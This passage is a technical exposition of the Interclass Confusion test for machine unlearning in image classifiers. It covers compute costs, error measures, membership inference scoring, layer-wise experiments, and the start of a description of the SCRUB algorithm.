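Goel and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-9, for 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and a much larger one, WideResNet-28x10, for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-100. Each step used a batch of 512 images, so this amounts to about 41 and 61 passes through the data. They worked on one PC with a single GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card and report these average times per method:

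| Method | How it works | Minutes | Share of retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model on the retained data | 49.93 | 100% |
| BadT | Imitates a random network on the deletion set and the original model elsewhere | 33.19 | 66% |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model's answers on the deletion set, then repairs the rest | 16.86 | 34% |
| CF | Continues training the whole network on the retained data | 10.52 | 21% |
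| SSD | Shrinks the weights that matter most for the deletion set | 1.80 | 4% |

BadT, SCRUB and CF all ran for 1,000 steps. BadT and SCRUB took longer than CF, probably because they also compute the outputs of one or two other networks. SSD is fast because it involves no training.

The table doesn't include the time spent finding good settings. For every data point in their results, the researchers tried 50 combinations of SSD's two settings and, for SCRUB, eight values of one setting, then kept the best for each method. If each trial took the average time, the search would have taken 90 minutes for SSD and about 135 for SCRUB, while retraining takes 50. SSD's figure may be too high, since an efficient program could reuse part of the calculation between trials. Still, a developer who had to search this widely would lose most or all of the time that unlearning was meant to save.

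Choosing the settings that give the best overall accuracy can favour a model that still confuses the pair. Goel and colleagues recommend scoring each model by the equally weighted average of its accuracy on a validation set and the share of deleted samples on which its prediction has changed. The developer can calculate this score without knowing the deleted samples' correct labels.

For one pair, one size and one seed, the two trainings take 100 minutes, CF and BadT take 44, and tuning SCRUB and SSD takes 225. The total is about six hours, or a little over 18 for three seeds, assuming that the original model takes as long to train as the retrained one. Five pairs with three seeds each would take almost four days on the same card. A study of partly identified swaps would take longer still, since each known fraction needs its own retrained model and unlearning runs.

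Newer timings for CIFAR-10 are much shorter, although they come from ordinary deletions rather than IC runs. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, training the original model took 7 minutes 46 seconds and retraining took 4 minutes 46 seconds, while every unlearning method finished within 3 minutes 5 seconds. At that speed, an evaluator could train both models for a configuration in under 13 minutes.

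Newatia and colleagues report cost as a share of retraining time, which makes results from different machines easier to compare. They deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the same share as in the main IC setting. CF-k and EU-k, two baselines that fine-tune or retrain only the last $k$ layers, each took 21% of the retraining time. SCRUB took 2%, compared with 34% in the 2024 study. The algorithm has the same name in both studies, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran it, such as the number of steps. Fisher forgetting, which adjusts the weights using an estimate of how much each one matters, took 183%, so it has no practical purpose at this scale, however well it does on the IC test.

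### Why the test stays in the laboratory

The evaluator has to swap the labels before training begins, so the test can't audit a model that is already in use. Suppose a customer asks a company to delete 50 correctly labeled photographs. Training on those photographs introduced no known error into the model, so the evaluator has no particular confusion to look for once the company says it has deleted them. The evaluator can at least test those 50 photographs directly with a membership inference attack, even if the result is unreliable.

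A company could plant an error in its product and check later whether its unlearning algorithm removes it, but nobody would want to release a classifier that gets nearly half of new cats and dogs wrong. A small swap would do less harm and still let the company check for memorisation. But the company would learn only whether the algorithm had removed the planted samples. An outside auditor would learn less, because a company that knows which samples are planted can take special care over them.

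Naturally occurring mistakes come closest to an exception. A developer who discovers that annotators mixed up two classes can measure the confusion in the deployed model before and after unlearning. But the developer will rarely have found every mislabelled sample, so they will usually lack both the complete deletion set that step 4 requires and clean data for training a reference.

The IC test therefore rates an unlearning algorithm together with a training procedure, a network and a dataset. A good rating is some evidence that the algorithm would work in similar conditions, but it can't show that a company actually ran the algorithm on its own model. The test is also impractical for large models, because it needs two trainings, and anyone with enough compute for those could retrain the model and so has little need for unlearning. Researchers have to run the test on small networks and assume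 that the algorithms would rank the same on large ones.

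## Scoring the confusion that remains

In the last step of the IC test, the evaluator scores each model's mistakes using a few cells of the confusion matrix.

### Targeted error and pair error

Write $C_{AB}$ for the number of class A samples that a model assigns to class B, and $C_{BA}$ for the reverse. With $|A|$ and $|B|$ for the number of samples in each class, the targeted error is

$$\frac{C_{AB} + C_{BA}}{|A| + |B|}.$$

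The *pair error* counts every mistake on the two classes, whichever wrong class the model chooses:

$$\frac{\sum_{k \neq A} C_{Ak} + \sum_{k \neq B} C_{Bk}}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 cats and 100 dogs. It labels 8 cats as dogs and 2 as trucks, and it labels 11 dogs as cats and 1 as a truck. Its targeted error, which counts only confusions between cats and dogs, is 19/200, or 9.5%. Its pair error also counts the three animals labeled as trucks, so it is 22/200, or 11%.

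The swapped labels taught the original model to classify some cats as dogs, but didn't link cats to trucks. A cat classified as a truck is therefore more likely to be an ordinary mistake than a trace of the deletion set. Pair error includes such mistakes, so it rises whenever a model is generally inaccurate. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes has a pair error of 90%, because it misclassifies nine cats in ten, but a targeted error of only 10%, because it classifies one cat in ten as a dog.

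*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* extends targeted error to more than two confused classes by adding up the mistakes between every pair of them. If $K$ is the set of confused classes, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i, j \in K,\, i \neq j} C_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in K} |i|}.$$

With $N$ confused classes out of $m$, random guessing gives a targeted error of $(N-1)/m$. If the labels of cats, dogs and deer in CIFAR-10 are mixed up, the random baseline is therefore 20%, compared with 10% for two confused classes. When the confused set includes all ten classes, the baseline is 90% and targeted error is the same as ordinary error. This is the case in the paper's control experiment, where randomly chosen samples each get a random wrong label.

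### Swapped samples and unseen samples

The evaluator scores predictions against the true classes, using the swapped samples to check for memorisation and unseen samples to check for property generalisation. For a cat labelled "dog" in training, only a prediction of "dog" counts as confusion.

The score on the swapped samples only partly measures memorisation. A model that confuses half of all new cats and dogs would probably confuse about half of the swapped ones too, even if it had memorised none of them. The gap between the scores on swapped and new samples is a better sign that the model has memorised particular pictures.

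Measuring confusion on a third set, the retained samples of the two classes, can miss the problem completely. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) ran a small version of the test with five CIFAR-10 classes and 100 training images in each. They swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes. Their original ResNet model, which had learned the correct labels of the retained images, made no mistakes on those images from the two classes but confused 46% of the unseen ones.

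### A worked example

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations* gives raw counts for its main CIFAR-10 setting, with 4,000 swapped training images and 2,000 test images of cats and dogs. The unlearned model here is a 110-layer network whose last 50 layers the researchers fine-tuned on the retained data. Dividing the counts by the size of each set gives the targeted errors:

| Model | Swapped samples confused | Targeted error | Unseen samples confused | Targeted error |
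|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 75.4% | 927 | 46.4% |
| Unlearned | 569 | 14.2% | 229 | 11.5% |
| Retrained | 390 | 9.8% | 184 | 9.2% |

The unlearned model's 14.2% means little by itself, because even the retrained model confuses 9.8% of the same images. What matters is how much of the avoidable confusion is still there. With $e$ for the targeted error of each model, that share is

$$\frac{e_{\text{unlearned}} - e_{\text{retrained}}}{e_{\text{original}} - e_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

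A value of 0 means that the unlearned model does as well as the retrained one, and a value of 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. For the swapped samples the result is

$$\frac{569 - 390}{3{,}016 - 390} = \frac{179}{2{,}626} \approx 7\%,$$

and for the unseen samples

$$\frac{229 - 184}{927 - 184} = \frac{45}{743} \approx 6\%.$$

This ratio is calculated here from the published counts, and the paper doesn't use it. It helps in comparing datasets or pairs of classes, since each has its own starting point and reference. The plain difference, which is what users would notice, is 4.5 percentage points on the swapped samples and a little over 2 on the unseen ones.

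The unlearned model has a slightly lower overall test error than the retrained one, at 9.25% against 9.33%. It still confuses 45 more cats and dogs with each other, but it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy on the full test set would therefore miss the remaining confusion.

The gap between the two scores is 29 percentage points for the original model and just under 3 for the unlearned one, so the unlearned model probably retains some information about the swapped pictures. For the retrained model the gap is about half a point, as expected, because it was trained on neither the swapped pictures nor the test pictures.

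The ratio is much less reliable when the counts are small. The CIFAR-100 version of the experiment, with maples and oaks, has only 200 unseen images. The original model confused 70 of them, the retrained model 31, and the unlearned model 36 after 62 passes of fine-tuning, which leaves 5/39, or about 13%, of the removable confusion. After 30 passes, the unlearned model confused 47 images, which leaves 41%. A difference of eleven images thus moves the result from mediocre to fairly good. On the 400 swapped training images, where the original model confused 395 and the retrained model 64, the final ratio is 7%, and a few images would change it less. Anyone who uses the ratio should give the counts with it.

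### Why the retrained model does not score zero

The retrained model was trained without any swapped labels but still confuses nearly one cat or dog in ten. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations* attributes this to noisy annotations in the retained data, which it describes as unavoidable in real datasets. If the people who labelled CIFAR-10 sometimes mistook a cat for a dog, the retrained model learned from those errors.

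*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) offers some evidence that such errors exist. The researchers started with models trained on the unaltered versions of CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used deliberately mislabelled test images to estimate how learning wrong labels shifts a model's weights, then gradually moved the weights in the opposite direction. For each dataset, they looked at the first 64 training images on which the model stopped giving the official label. Many looked mislabelled or ambiguous, and the rest were unusual examples of their class. This shows that the standard datasets contain bad labels, but not how many, and it doesn't measure mistakes between cats and dogs.

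Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Cats and dogs look alike in pictures 32 pixels wide, and *Deep Unlearning* found that networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels also confuse them. The retrained model also had only half the usual number of cat and dog pictures to learn from. Errors in the test labels could add a little more, since correctly recognising a dog that the dataset labels as a cat counts as a mistake.

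The paper also suggests that a targeted error below that of a randomly initialised model might be enough to pass the test, but that this can't be a requirement because even its retrained models score higher. That is clearly true for CIFAR-100, where the retrained model mistakes about 16% of maples and oaks for each other, while random guessing among 100 classes would do so for 1%. For CIFAR-10, however, the retrained model's errors of 9.8% and 9.2% are slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing.

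A random guesser can have a lower targeted error on maples and oaks than a trained network, because most of its guesses fall in the 98 other classes, and targeted error does not count those guesses.

### The classifier that always answers "frog"

Take this to the extreme with a classifier that answers "frog" to every picture. It never calls a cat a dog or a dog a cat, so both cells in the numerator are empty:

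$$\frac{0 + 0}{1{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 0.$$

This useless model does better than the retrained one when judged by targeted error alone. But its pair error is 100%, and among the other eight classes it gets only the frogs right.

Less extreme cases can occur in practice. An algorithm that pushes a model away from its old answers on the deletion set may change "dog" to "deer" as easily as to "cat". In the experiment by Kurmanji and colleagues, BadT cut the number of confused test images from 92 to 27 out of 200, but the model still misclassified 47% of the images from the two classes.

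Pair error catches both of these failures, but it misses damage outside the pair. The following invented classifiers for CIFAR-10 show why an evaluator needs a third number:

| Classifier | Targeted error | Pair error | Error on the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Always answers "frog" | 0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Calls cats and dogs frogs, gets the rest right | 0% | 100% | 0% |
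| Gets cats and dogs right, calls the rest frogs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The last classifier has a perfect score on both measures of confusion, but it can no longer recognise a truck or a ship. This failure shows up only in its error on the other classes.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that third number because it includes the confused pair. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so removing their confusion improves overall accuracy considerably, which can hide harm to other classes. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations*, the overall test error was 16.0% for the original model and 9.3% for the retrained one. On the eight classes that the swap did not touch, the error was 6.9% for the original model, 6.4% for the retrained one, and 6.1% after fine-tuning the last 50 layers. Unlearning did no visible damage to performance on these eight classes, which the overall error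 could not have shown.

### Names in later papers

Later researchers have kept these measures but changed their names, and some of the new names are easy to misread. What Kurmanji and colleagues call IC-Err is the pair error. Their Fgt-Err is the numerator of targeted error without the division:

$$\text{Fgt-Err} = C_{AB} + C_{BA}.$$

The reported results for the original ResNet model list an IC-Err of 56.0 and an Fgt-Err of 92.0. If both were percentages, the model would have confused the two classes with each other (92%) more often than it made any mistake on them (56%), which is impossible. The 92 is a count out of 200 test images, so the targeted error is 46%. The retrained model had an IC-Err of 24.0 and an Fgt-Err of 18.3, averaged over three runs, or a targeted error of about 9%.

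The same paper also reports a *forget error*, which sounds like Fgt-Err but runs in the opposite direction. It is the share of the deletion set on which the model's answer differs from the label in the training data. In the IC test those labels are wrong, so a good unlearned model should disagree with them and a higher forget error is better. For a swapped cat, any answer except "dog" counts as a forget error, while only "dog" counts towards targeted error. On the swapped samples, therefore,

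$$\text{forget error} = 1 - \text{targeted error}.$$

The three models in the worked example have forget errors of about 25%, 86% and 90%. The classifier that always answers "frog" has a forget error of 100%, so this measure needs the same safeguards.

Goel and colleagues replaced the errors with accuracies in their 2024 paper. *Corrected accuracy* is the share of unseen samples from the two classes that the model classifies correctly, or one minus the pair error. *Retain accuracy* is the same share for all other classes. One drawback of using pair error instead of targeted error is that corrected accuracy also falls when a model mistakes cats for deer, which may have nothing to do with the swapped labels. The benefit is that a model can't get a good corrected accuracy by spreading its answers across many classes.

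For the swapped training samples, Goel and colleagues use the more general term *clean-label accuracy*, meaning accuracy against the correct labels. Newatia and colleagues instead describe corrected accuracy as performance on the corrupted part of the training data, so the term can refer to unseen samples in one paper and training samples in another.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call accuracy on the corrupted training samples *healed*. They again use the correct labels, so a model gets credit only for recovering the right answer, not for merely avoiding the wrong one. They multiply this by *utility*, which is accuracy on a clean test set. The always-"frog" classifier scores zero because it heals nothing. The classifier that recognises only cats, dogs and frogs could heal every swapped sample, but its utility is 30%, so it would score 30%.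 A single number makes it easy to rank many algorithms but hides where they fail. For example, a model with 90% healed and 70% utility gets the same 63% as one with the figures reversed.

| Name | Samples | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC-Err | Classes A and B | Share assigned to any wrong class | Lower |
| Fgt-Err | Classes A and B | Number of A/B mistakes | Lower |
| Forget error | Swapped samples | Share not assigned to their swapped label | Higher |
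| Corrected accuracy, as Goel and colleagues use it | Unseen samples of A and B | Share classified correctly | Higher |
| Retain accuracy | Unseen samples of other classes | Share classified correctly | Higher |
| Healed | Swapped samples | Share classified correctly | Higher |
| Utility | Whole clean test set | Share classified correctly | Higher |

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations* also uses "targeted error" in its experiments on deleting a whole class, where it means the share of that class's pictures that the model still classifies correctly. These correct answers count as errors because the model should no longer be able to give them.

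### The membership inference version

The measures so far use only the class that a model finally chooses. A model may have stopped calling the swapped cats dogs but still give "dog" a suspiciously high probability for them. To detect this, *Towards Adversarial Evaluations* adapts a simple membership inference attack by Song and Mittal, which compares a model's probabilities with a separate threshold for each class. For cats and dogs it works as follows:

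1. Take the swapped cats and the unseen cats, and draw a random subset of the larger group so that both are the same size. In CIFAR-10 this leaves about 1,000 of each.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to "dog", the swapped label, for every picture in both groups.
3. Divide the pictures into two halves. On the first half, find the threshold that best separates the groups, treating pictures above it as swapped samples and those below it as unseen.
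4. Apply the threshold to the second half and record how often it is right.
5. Do the same for dogs, using the probability of "cat", and take the weighted average. Repeat everything with new random subsets and average the results of 20 runs.

Suppose the second half contains 500 swapped cats and 500 unseen ones, and the threshold is a "dog" probability of 0.3. If 350 of the swapped cats and 200 of the unseen ones are above it, the attack correctly identifies 350 swapped cats and 300 unseen ones, an accuracy of 65%. Guessing would give 50%, because the groups are the same size.

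The evaluator needs to use the same target label for both groups. If the target were "dog" for the swapped cats but the correct label, "cat", for the unseen ones, a good model would assign a low probability to the target in the first group and a high probability in the second. The attack could then separate the groups almost perfectly, even if the model had been trained on neither. When the target is "dog" for both, a difference in probability suggests that the model retains information about the swapped pictures.

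The retrained model can still score a little above 50%, because the attack learns directly from the two groups and may pick up accidental differences between them. The paper therefore suggests using the score of an exactly unlearned model as the reference. Kurmanji and colleagues ran a similar attack after ordinary deletions, with a classifier that uses each sample's loss, and it was right 49% to 55% of the time on their retrained models. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model in the worked example scored about 54% in the threshold attack, within that range, though the two attacks are not identical.

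Like other membership inference attacks, this one cannot detect confusion about new pictures. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for every cat, swapped or unseen, no threshold can separate the swapped cats from the unseen ones, and the attack scores 50%. That model misclassifies every cat as a dog, so an evaluator who reports the attack's score still has to report the targeted error on unseen samples.

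## What the test detects inside a network

The IC test scores only a model's predictions, so it doesn't show which parts of the network cause any leftover confusion. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* investigates this with two simple unlearning algorithms, EU-k and CF-k, which change only the last $k$ layers of a network. If the confusion disappears only when $k$ is large, some of its causes must lie well before the last layer.

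### EU-k and CF-k as a measuring scale

Each layer of a deep network works on the output of the layer before it. The last layer takes what the earlier ones have computed, usually called the image's *features*, and turns it into a score for every class. EU-k, short for exact unlearning of the last $k$ layers, works as follows:

1. Take the original model and freeze all layers except the last $k$, so that further training can't change them.
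2. Give the last $k$ layers new random weights.
3. Train those layers on the retained data, using the same procedure and the same number of passes as for the original model.

CF-k skips step 2 and trains for half as many passes. The "CF" stands for catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned from samples no longer in its training data. Neither algorithm needs the deleted samples.

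Early layers mostly respond to generic patterns such as edges, and later layers to patterns specific to the dataset. The researchers therefore expected most of the deletion set's influence to be in the later layers, which also take less compute to train.

At $k = 0$, EU-k changes nothing, and when $k$ covers the whole network, it is the same as retraining. EU-50 replaces every layer that EU-10 replaces, plus 40 more. Increasing $k$ therefore produces a series of models that should have forgotten progressively more, which is useful for judging tests of unlearning. A good test should distinguish the models with small $k$ from the retrained model, and its scores should improve steadily as $k$ grows.

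The scale ranks models, but its steps are very uneven. In the standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, the last layer has only 650 of about 1.7 million weights. The last 10 layers have about 19% of the weights and the last 50 about 83%, because the later layers are wider.

Some later researchers have used only the smallest $k$. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) includes EU-k and CF-k among its baselines but, for convenience, changes only the final layer. Beating EU-1 is much easier than beating EU-50, so the choice of $k$ matters when interpreting such comparisons.

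### Four kinds of deletion

The main experiment in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations* applied both algorithms to ResNet-110 with $k$ set to 1, 10 and 50, averaging over three random seeds. The researchers compared four kinds of deletion, each with 4,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 400 in CIFAR-100:

| Deletion | Samples removed | Separates the levels on deleted samples? | Separates them on unseen samples? |
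|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Correctly labelled images from every class | Barely | No |
| Class removal | Every image of one class | No | No |
| Random label noise | Images from every class, each with a random wrong label | By error, but not by membership inference | No |
| Interclass Confusion | Images of two classes with their labels swapped | Yes | Yes |

Class removal was the least sensitive test. EU-1 already matched the retrained model's scores, although every layer except the one it retrained had been trained on the deleted class. A separate class-removal experiment, with five classes and a 20-layer network, was slightly more sensitive. EU-1 still recognised 4.3% of unseen images from the deleted class, while EU-10 recognised none.

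The IC test separates the models. CF-10 confused 31% of the swapped CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75% for the original model and 14% for CF-50, the unlearned model in the earlier worked example. Error on the other eight classes barely changed, so general damage to the network can't explain the differences.

Random label noise worked as well as the IC test when the researchers measured error on the deleted samples. They conclude that the noise has no detectable effect on unseen data, but their CIFAR-10 figures show a small one. Error on the full test set was 14.3% for the original model, 12.8% after EU-1, 12.0% after EU-10, 10.4% after EU-50 and 8.8% after retraining. This is the expected order, though EU-1 and EU-10 are too close to separate, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points. CIFAR-100 showed no such trend.

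The two kinds of wrong label did roughly similar amounts of harm overall. Random label noise caused about 550 extra mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, spread over every class. Swapping cat and dog labels caused 743 extra confusions between the two classes, all on the 2,000 cat and dog images. The IC test probably gets much of its sensitivity from this concentration, because the evaluator knows which errors to count.

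CF-k removed almost as much confusion as EU-k in half the passes. The learning-rate schedule repeatedly jumps back to a high value, which might erase old information, so the researchers tested CF-50 without the jumps. It confused 234 unseen cats and dogs instead of 229, so the schedule made little difference. The number of layers trained mattered more than the length of training. Six passes training the last 50 layers left fewer swapped images confused than thirty passes training the last 10.

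### Why changing the last layer can look like forgetting

The last layer has a separate set of weights for each class, plus a constant called the bias that it adds to the class's score. Suppose a photograph of an airplane gets a score of 9 for "airplane", 4 for "ship" and 3 for "bird". Lowering the airplane bias by 10 changes the first score to −1, so the model answers "ship". It will now hardly ever answer "airplane", although its features still distinguish airplanes from ships as well as before. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) makes the same point.

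Retraining the last layer without any airplanes has a similar effect. No retained image has the label "airplane", so training only pushes the airplane score down.

This shortcut doesn't work for swapped labels. The last layer still has to assign "cat" and "dog" to the right animals, which it can do only if the frozen layers produce different features for cats and dogs. Those layers learned from labels that distinguished the two no better than chance, so even the best possible last layer may make many mistakes on both old and new pictures.

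Changing only a network's last layer can make it appear to have forgotten a deleted class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* applies seven unlearning algorithms to a ResNet-18, changing either the full network or only the last layer. When one CIFAR-10 class was deleted, every last-layer version had at most 0.01% accuracy on that class and at least 93% on the retained classes. Fine-tuning the full network on the retained data left accuracy on the deleted class at 48%, while fine-tuning only the last layer reduced it to zero. Judged only by accuracy on the deleted class, last-layer fine-tuning therefore looks like the more effective unlearning method, although it changes less of the network.

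Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, built such an algorithm on purpose. They froze every layer of a ResNet-18 except the last, then trained that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the deleted class ruled out. This took 6.2 seconds. The algorithm did better than five others against a membership inference attack and came second in how closely its outputs matched the retrained model's. The resulting model's features were identical to the original model's because the layers that produce them hadn't changed.

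*Towards Adversarial Evaluations* concludes that algorithms that change only the final layer can't handle arbitrary deletions. It names the method of Izzo and colleagues, which works on linear models and so can be applied to the last layer of a deep network. The conclusion assumes that the earlier layers learned from the deletion set. The paper allows that changing only the last layer may be enough if the developer trained the earlier layers with differential privacy. The same should be true if the developer took those layers from a network trained on other data and kept them frozen, since the deleted samples could then have affected only the last layer.

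### How far back the traces go

The researchers repeated the experiment with ResNets of 20, 56 and 110 layers and found that the results depended on the fraction of layers changed. The IC test still detected a difference from the retrained model after EU-k had retrained almost 30% of the layers from scratch. In the standard versions of these networks, those layers hold roughly two-thirds of the weights, so the traces survived more retraining than the layer count suggests.

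A good IC score at $k = 50$, where EU-k retrains the final half of the network, is weak evidence that the early layers are free of the planted confusion. The first half may contain little that is specific to cats and dogs, and almost all the confusion may be gone. Or the first half may still contain traces of it, but the new second half is large enough to work around them and give the right answers. The IC test can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the network's answers.

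Broader research on wrong labels supports the idea that they change layers below the last. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) looks at where a network places mislabelled images in its feature space. When the class on the label was excluded, the nearest remaining class was the image's true class in only 0% to 8% of cases, below chance in every CIFAR-10 setting. Learning the wrong label had moved the image's features away from its true class, so a cat labelled "dog" would be no closer to the other cats than to, say, the trucks. If the network handled wrong labels only in its last layer, we would not expect the features to move like this.

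### Leftover information or missing knowledge

A poor IC score after EU-1 can mean that the frozen layers still encode particular swapped pictures. It can also mean that those layers never learned the features needed to tell cats from dogs, which isn't leftover information in the ordinary sense.

Erasing alone can't teach a model a distinction that the original model never learned. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations* therefore concludes that an unlearning algorithm may need to be able to learn, and predicts that algorithms that don't use the retained data will do badly on the IC test.

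Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a related result for a very small network. (Sanyal is also an author of the IC paper.) Each sample in their construction offers two clues to its label:

- a simple shortcut that works for every sample;
- the product of two signs, which gives the right label in the retained data and the wrong one in the deletion set.

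The deletion set is only a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data, but its samples carry the second clue much more strongly than the rest. In the full dataset, the second clue cancels out between the two groups, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the deletion set, the second clue becomes useful, and the retrained model relies on it almost entirely.

The proof then follows unlearning algorithms that start from the original model. One trains on the deletion set with random labels and, in a second version, also fine-tunes on the retained data. In both versions, the strength of the shortcut relative to the new feature approaches

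$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For a deletion set of 1%, this ratio is 49.5, while in the retrained model it falls towards zero. Gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from its answers on the deletion set, eventually reaches the right balance but can take almost as long as retraining.

Swapping the labels of cats and dogs is a similar case, since the wrong labels cancel the right ones. The theorem shows that a model can differ from the retrained one because it lacks something, even if the unlearning algorithm has suppressed everything it should, but it doesn't show that labels cancel this way in a ResNet-110.

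The membership inference version of the IC test helps somewhat to separate the two causes, because it compares swapped pictures with unseen ones of the same class. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 78% of the time after CF-10 and 58% after CF-50. Missing knowledge about maples and oaks should affect both groups about equally, so the 78% accuracy suggests that the network retains traces of particular pictures. Confusion on unseen samples is harder to interpret because either cause could produce it.

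### CutMix and early stopping

How the developer trains the original model affects how much of it an unlearning algorithm has to change later. In the IC experiments, CutMix and early stopping (halving the number of training passes) each greatly reduced how many swapped labels the original model memorised, but hardly changed its confusion on unseen samples.

The same unlearning algorithm then removed more of the confusion. With both techniques, changing 10 layers worked almost as well as changing 50 layers of an ordinarily trained model. The results on unseen samples are more convincing because the original models started with similar levels of confusion on them. On the swapped samples, part of the advantage comes from a better starting point. Longer unlearning can't explain the gain from early stopping, because the researchers also halved the number of unlearning passes.

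CutMix also lowered the original model's error on the 98 CIFAR-100 classes outside the confused pair, from 32.5% to 27.3%. Early stopping slightly raised the error on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, from 6.5% to 7.9%. A developer who expects to delete data later therefore has a good reason to try CutMix first.

### Later evidence from the inner layers

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that unlearned models keep information below the last layer. But most of these experiments deleted whole classes, so they don't directly test what happens to swapped labels.

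In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used unlearning algorithms to remove 100 of 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. They compared features using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same images. Every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the one retrained without those classes. When the algorithms could change only the last layer, the features and output scores stayed close to those produced by changing the full network. They infer that the algorithms mainly alter the last layer even when free to change every layer.

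*Erase at the Core* (2026) applies the same measure layer by layer. Five existing algorithms left the network very similar to the original at every layer. One was COLA, which Jeon and colleagues had designed to remove information from inner layers. This similarity alone doesn't prove failure, because a model retrained on the other 900 classes would probably resemble the original too. The comparison by Kim and colleagues is stronger because it includes the retrained model.

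Another approach is to freeze a model's features and train a new last layer on all the data, including the deleted class. If the new layer recognises the deleted class, the features must contain enough information to identify it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, this raised accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class from zero to 92% for a model unlearned with random labels. But the retrained model, which had never trained on that class, also reached 77%. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 85%, more than the original model's 75%. Features learned from other classes are evidently useful for recognising new ones, so a high score on this test doesn't by itself show that a model kept information about the deleted class.

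*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) includes a test that separates the models better. It fits one linear map from a model's features to the original model's features, then measures how often the deleted class can be recognised. The results for a deleted class of MNIST digits were:

| Model | Accuracy on the deleted class | With a refitted last layer | With features mapped to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
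| Original | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Retrained | 0% | 95.3% | 58.6% |
| Fine-tuned on retained data | 0% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the deletion set with ordinary training on the retained data. With a refitted last layer, all five models looked much the same. With the mapping, the retrained models scored between 47% and 71%, and all three unlearned models scored well above that range. The unlearned models' features were therefore closer to the original model's than learning from other digits alone would explain. Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, showed the same pattern.

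Dolgova and colleagues also looked for features that the unlearned models lacked. They used eight algorithms to delete 20 CIFAR-100 classes from a small vision transformer. Most did well on standard measures, but none produced features close to the retrained model's on the deleted classes. To see whether this mattered, they froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while the model unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. For SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the deletion set, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the missing features caused the loss.

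Traces can also come back without anyone using the deleted data again. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), deleted individual samples from image classifiers, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retained data alone. Accuracy on the deleted samples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. CF-k uses the same kind of fine-tuning to make a network forget, and in the IC experiments more of this fine-tuning generally reduced the confusion. The results may differ because correctly labelled cats and dogs in the retained data contradict the swapped labels, while the retained data may contain nothing that contradicts an ordinary deleted sample.

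## How unlearning algorithms score when every swapped sample is known

EU-k and CF-k are deliberately simple and more useful for studying the IC test than for unlearning. In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues used the test to compare algorithms that a developer might want to run, including their own, SCRUB, which performed much better than the others. Their results also contradict the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes most of the confusion.

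### The 2023 experiment

The small-scale experiment used CIFAR-5, the five-class subset of CIFAR-10 already described, in which the confused classes are airplanes and automobiles. It also used Lacuna-5, a same-sized dataset of photographs of five celebrities from the larger VGG-Faces collection. The researchers gave every algorithm the full list of 100 swapped images, 50 from each confused class. They ran three random seeds on two networks, a slimmed-down ResNet-18 and All-CNN, which is built from convolutional layers.

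The networks were pretrained to classify CIFAR-100, or a separate set of 100 celebrities, before they were trained on the data with the swapped labels.

### How SCRUB works

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy, which starts with the same weights. For an image $x$, let $p_o(x)$ be the class probabilities from the frozen copy and $p_u(x)$ those from the copy in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

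$$d(x) = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_o(x) \,\|\, p_u(x)\right).$$

With $N_r$ retained samples and $N_f$ deleted ones, SCRUB tries to minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} \ell(x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{deleted}} d(x).$$

The first sum keeps the model close to its old answers on the retained data, and the second is the ordinary training loss $\ell$ on the same data. The third has a minus sign, so the model does better the further it moves from its old answers on the deletion set. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the known fraction.)

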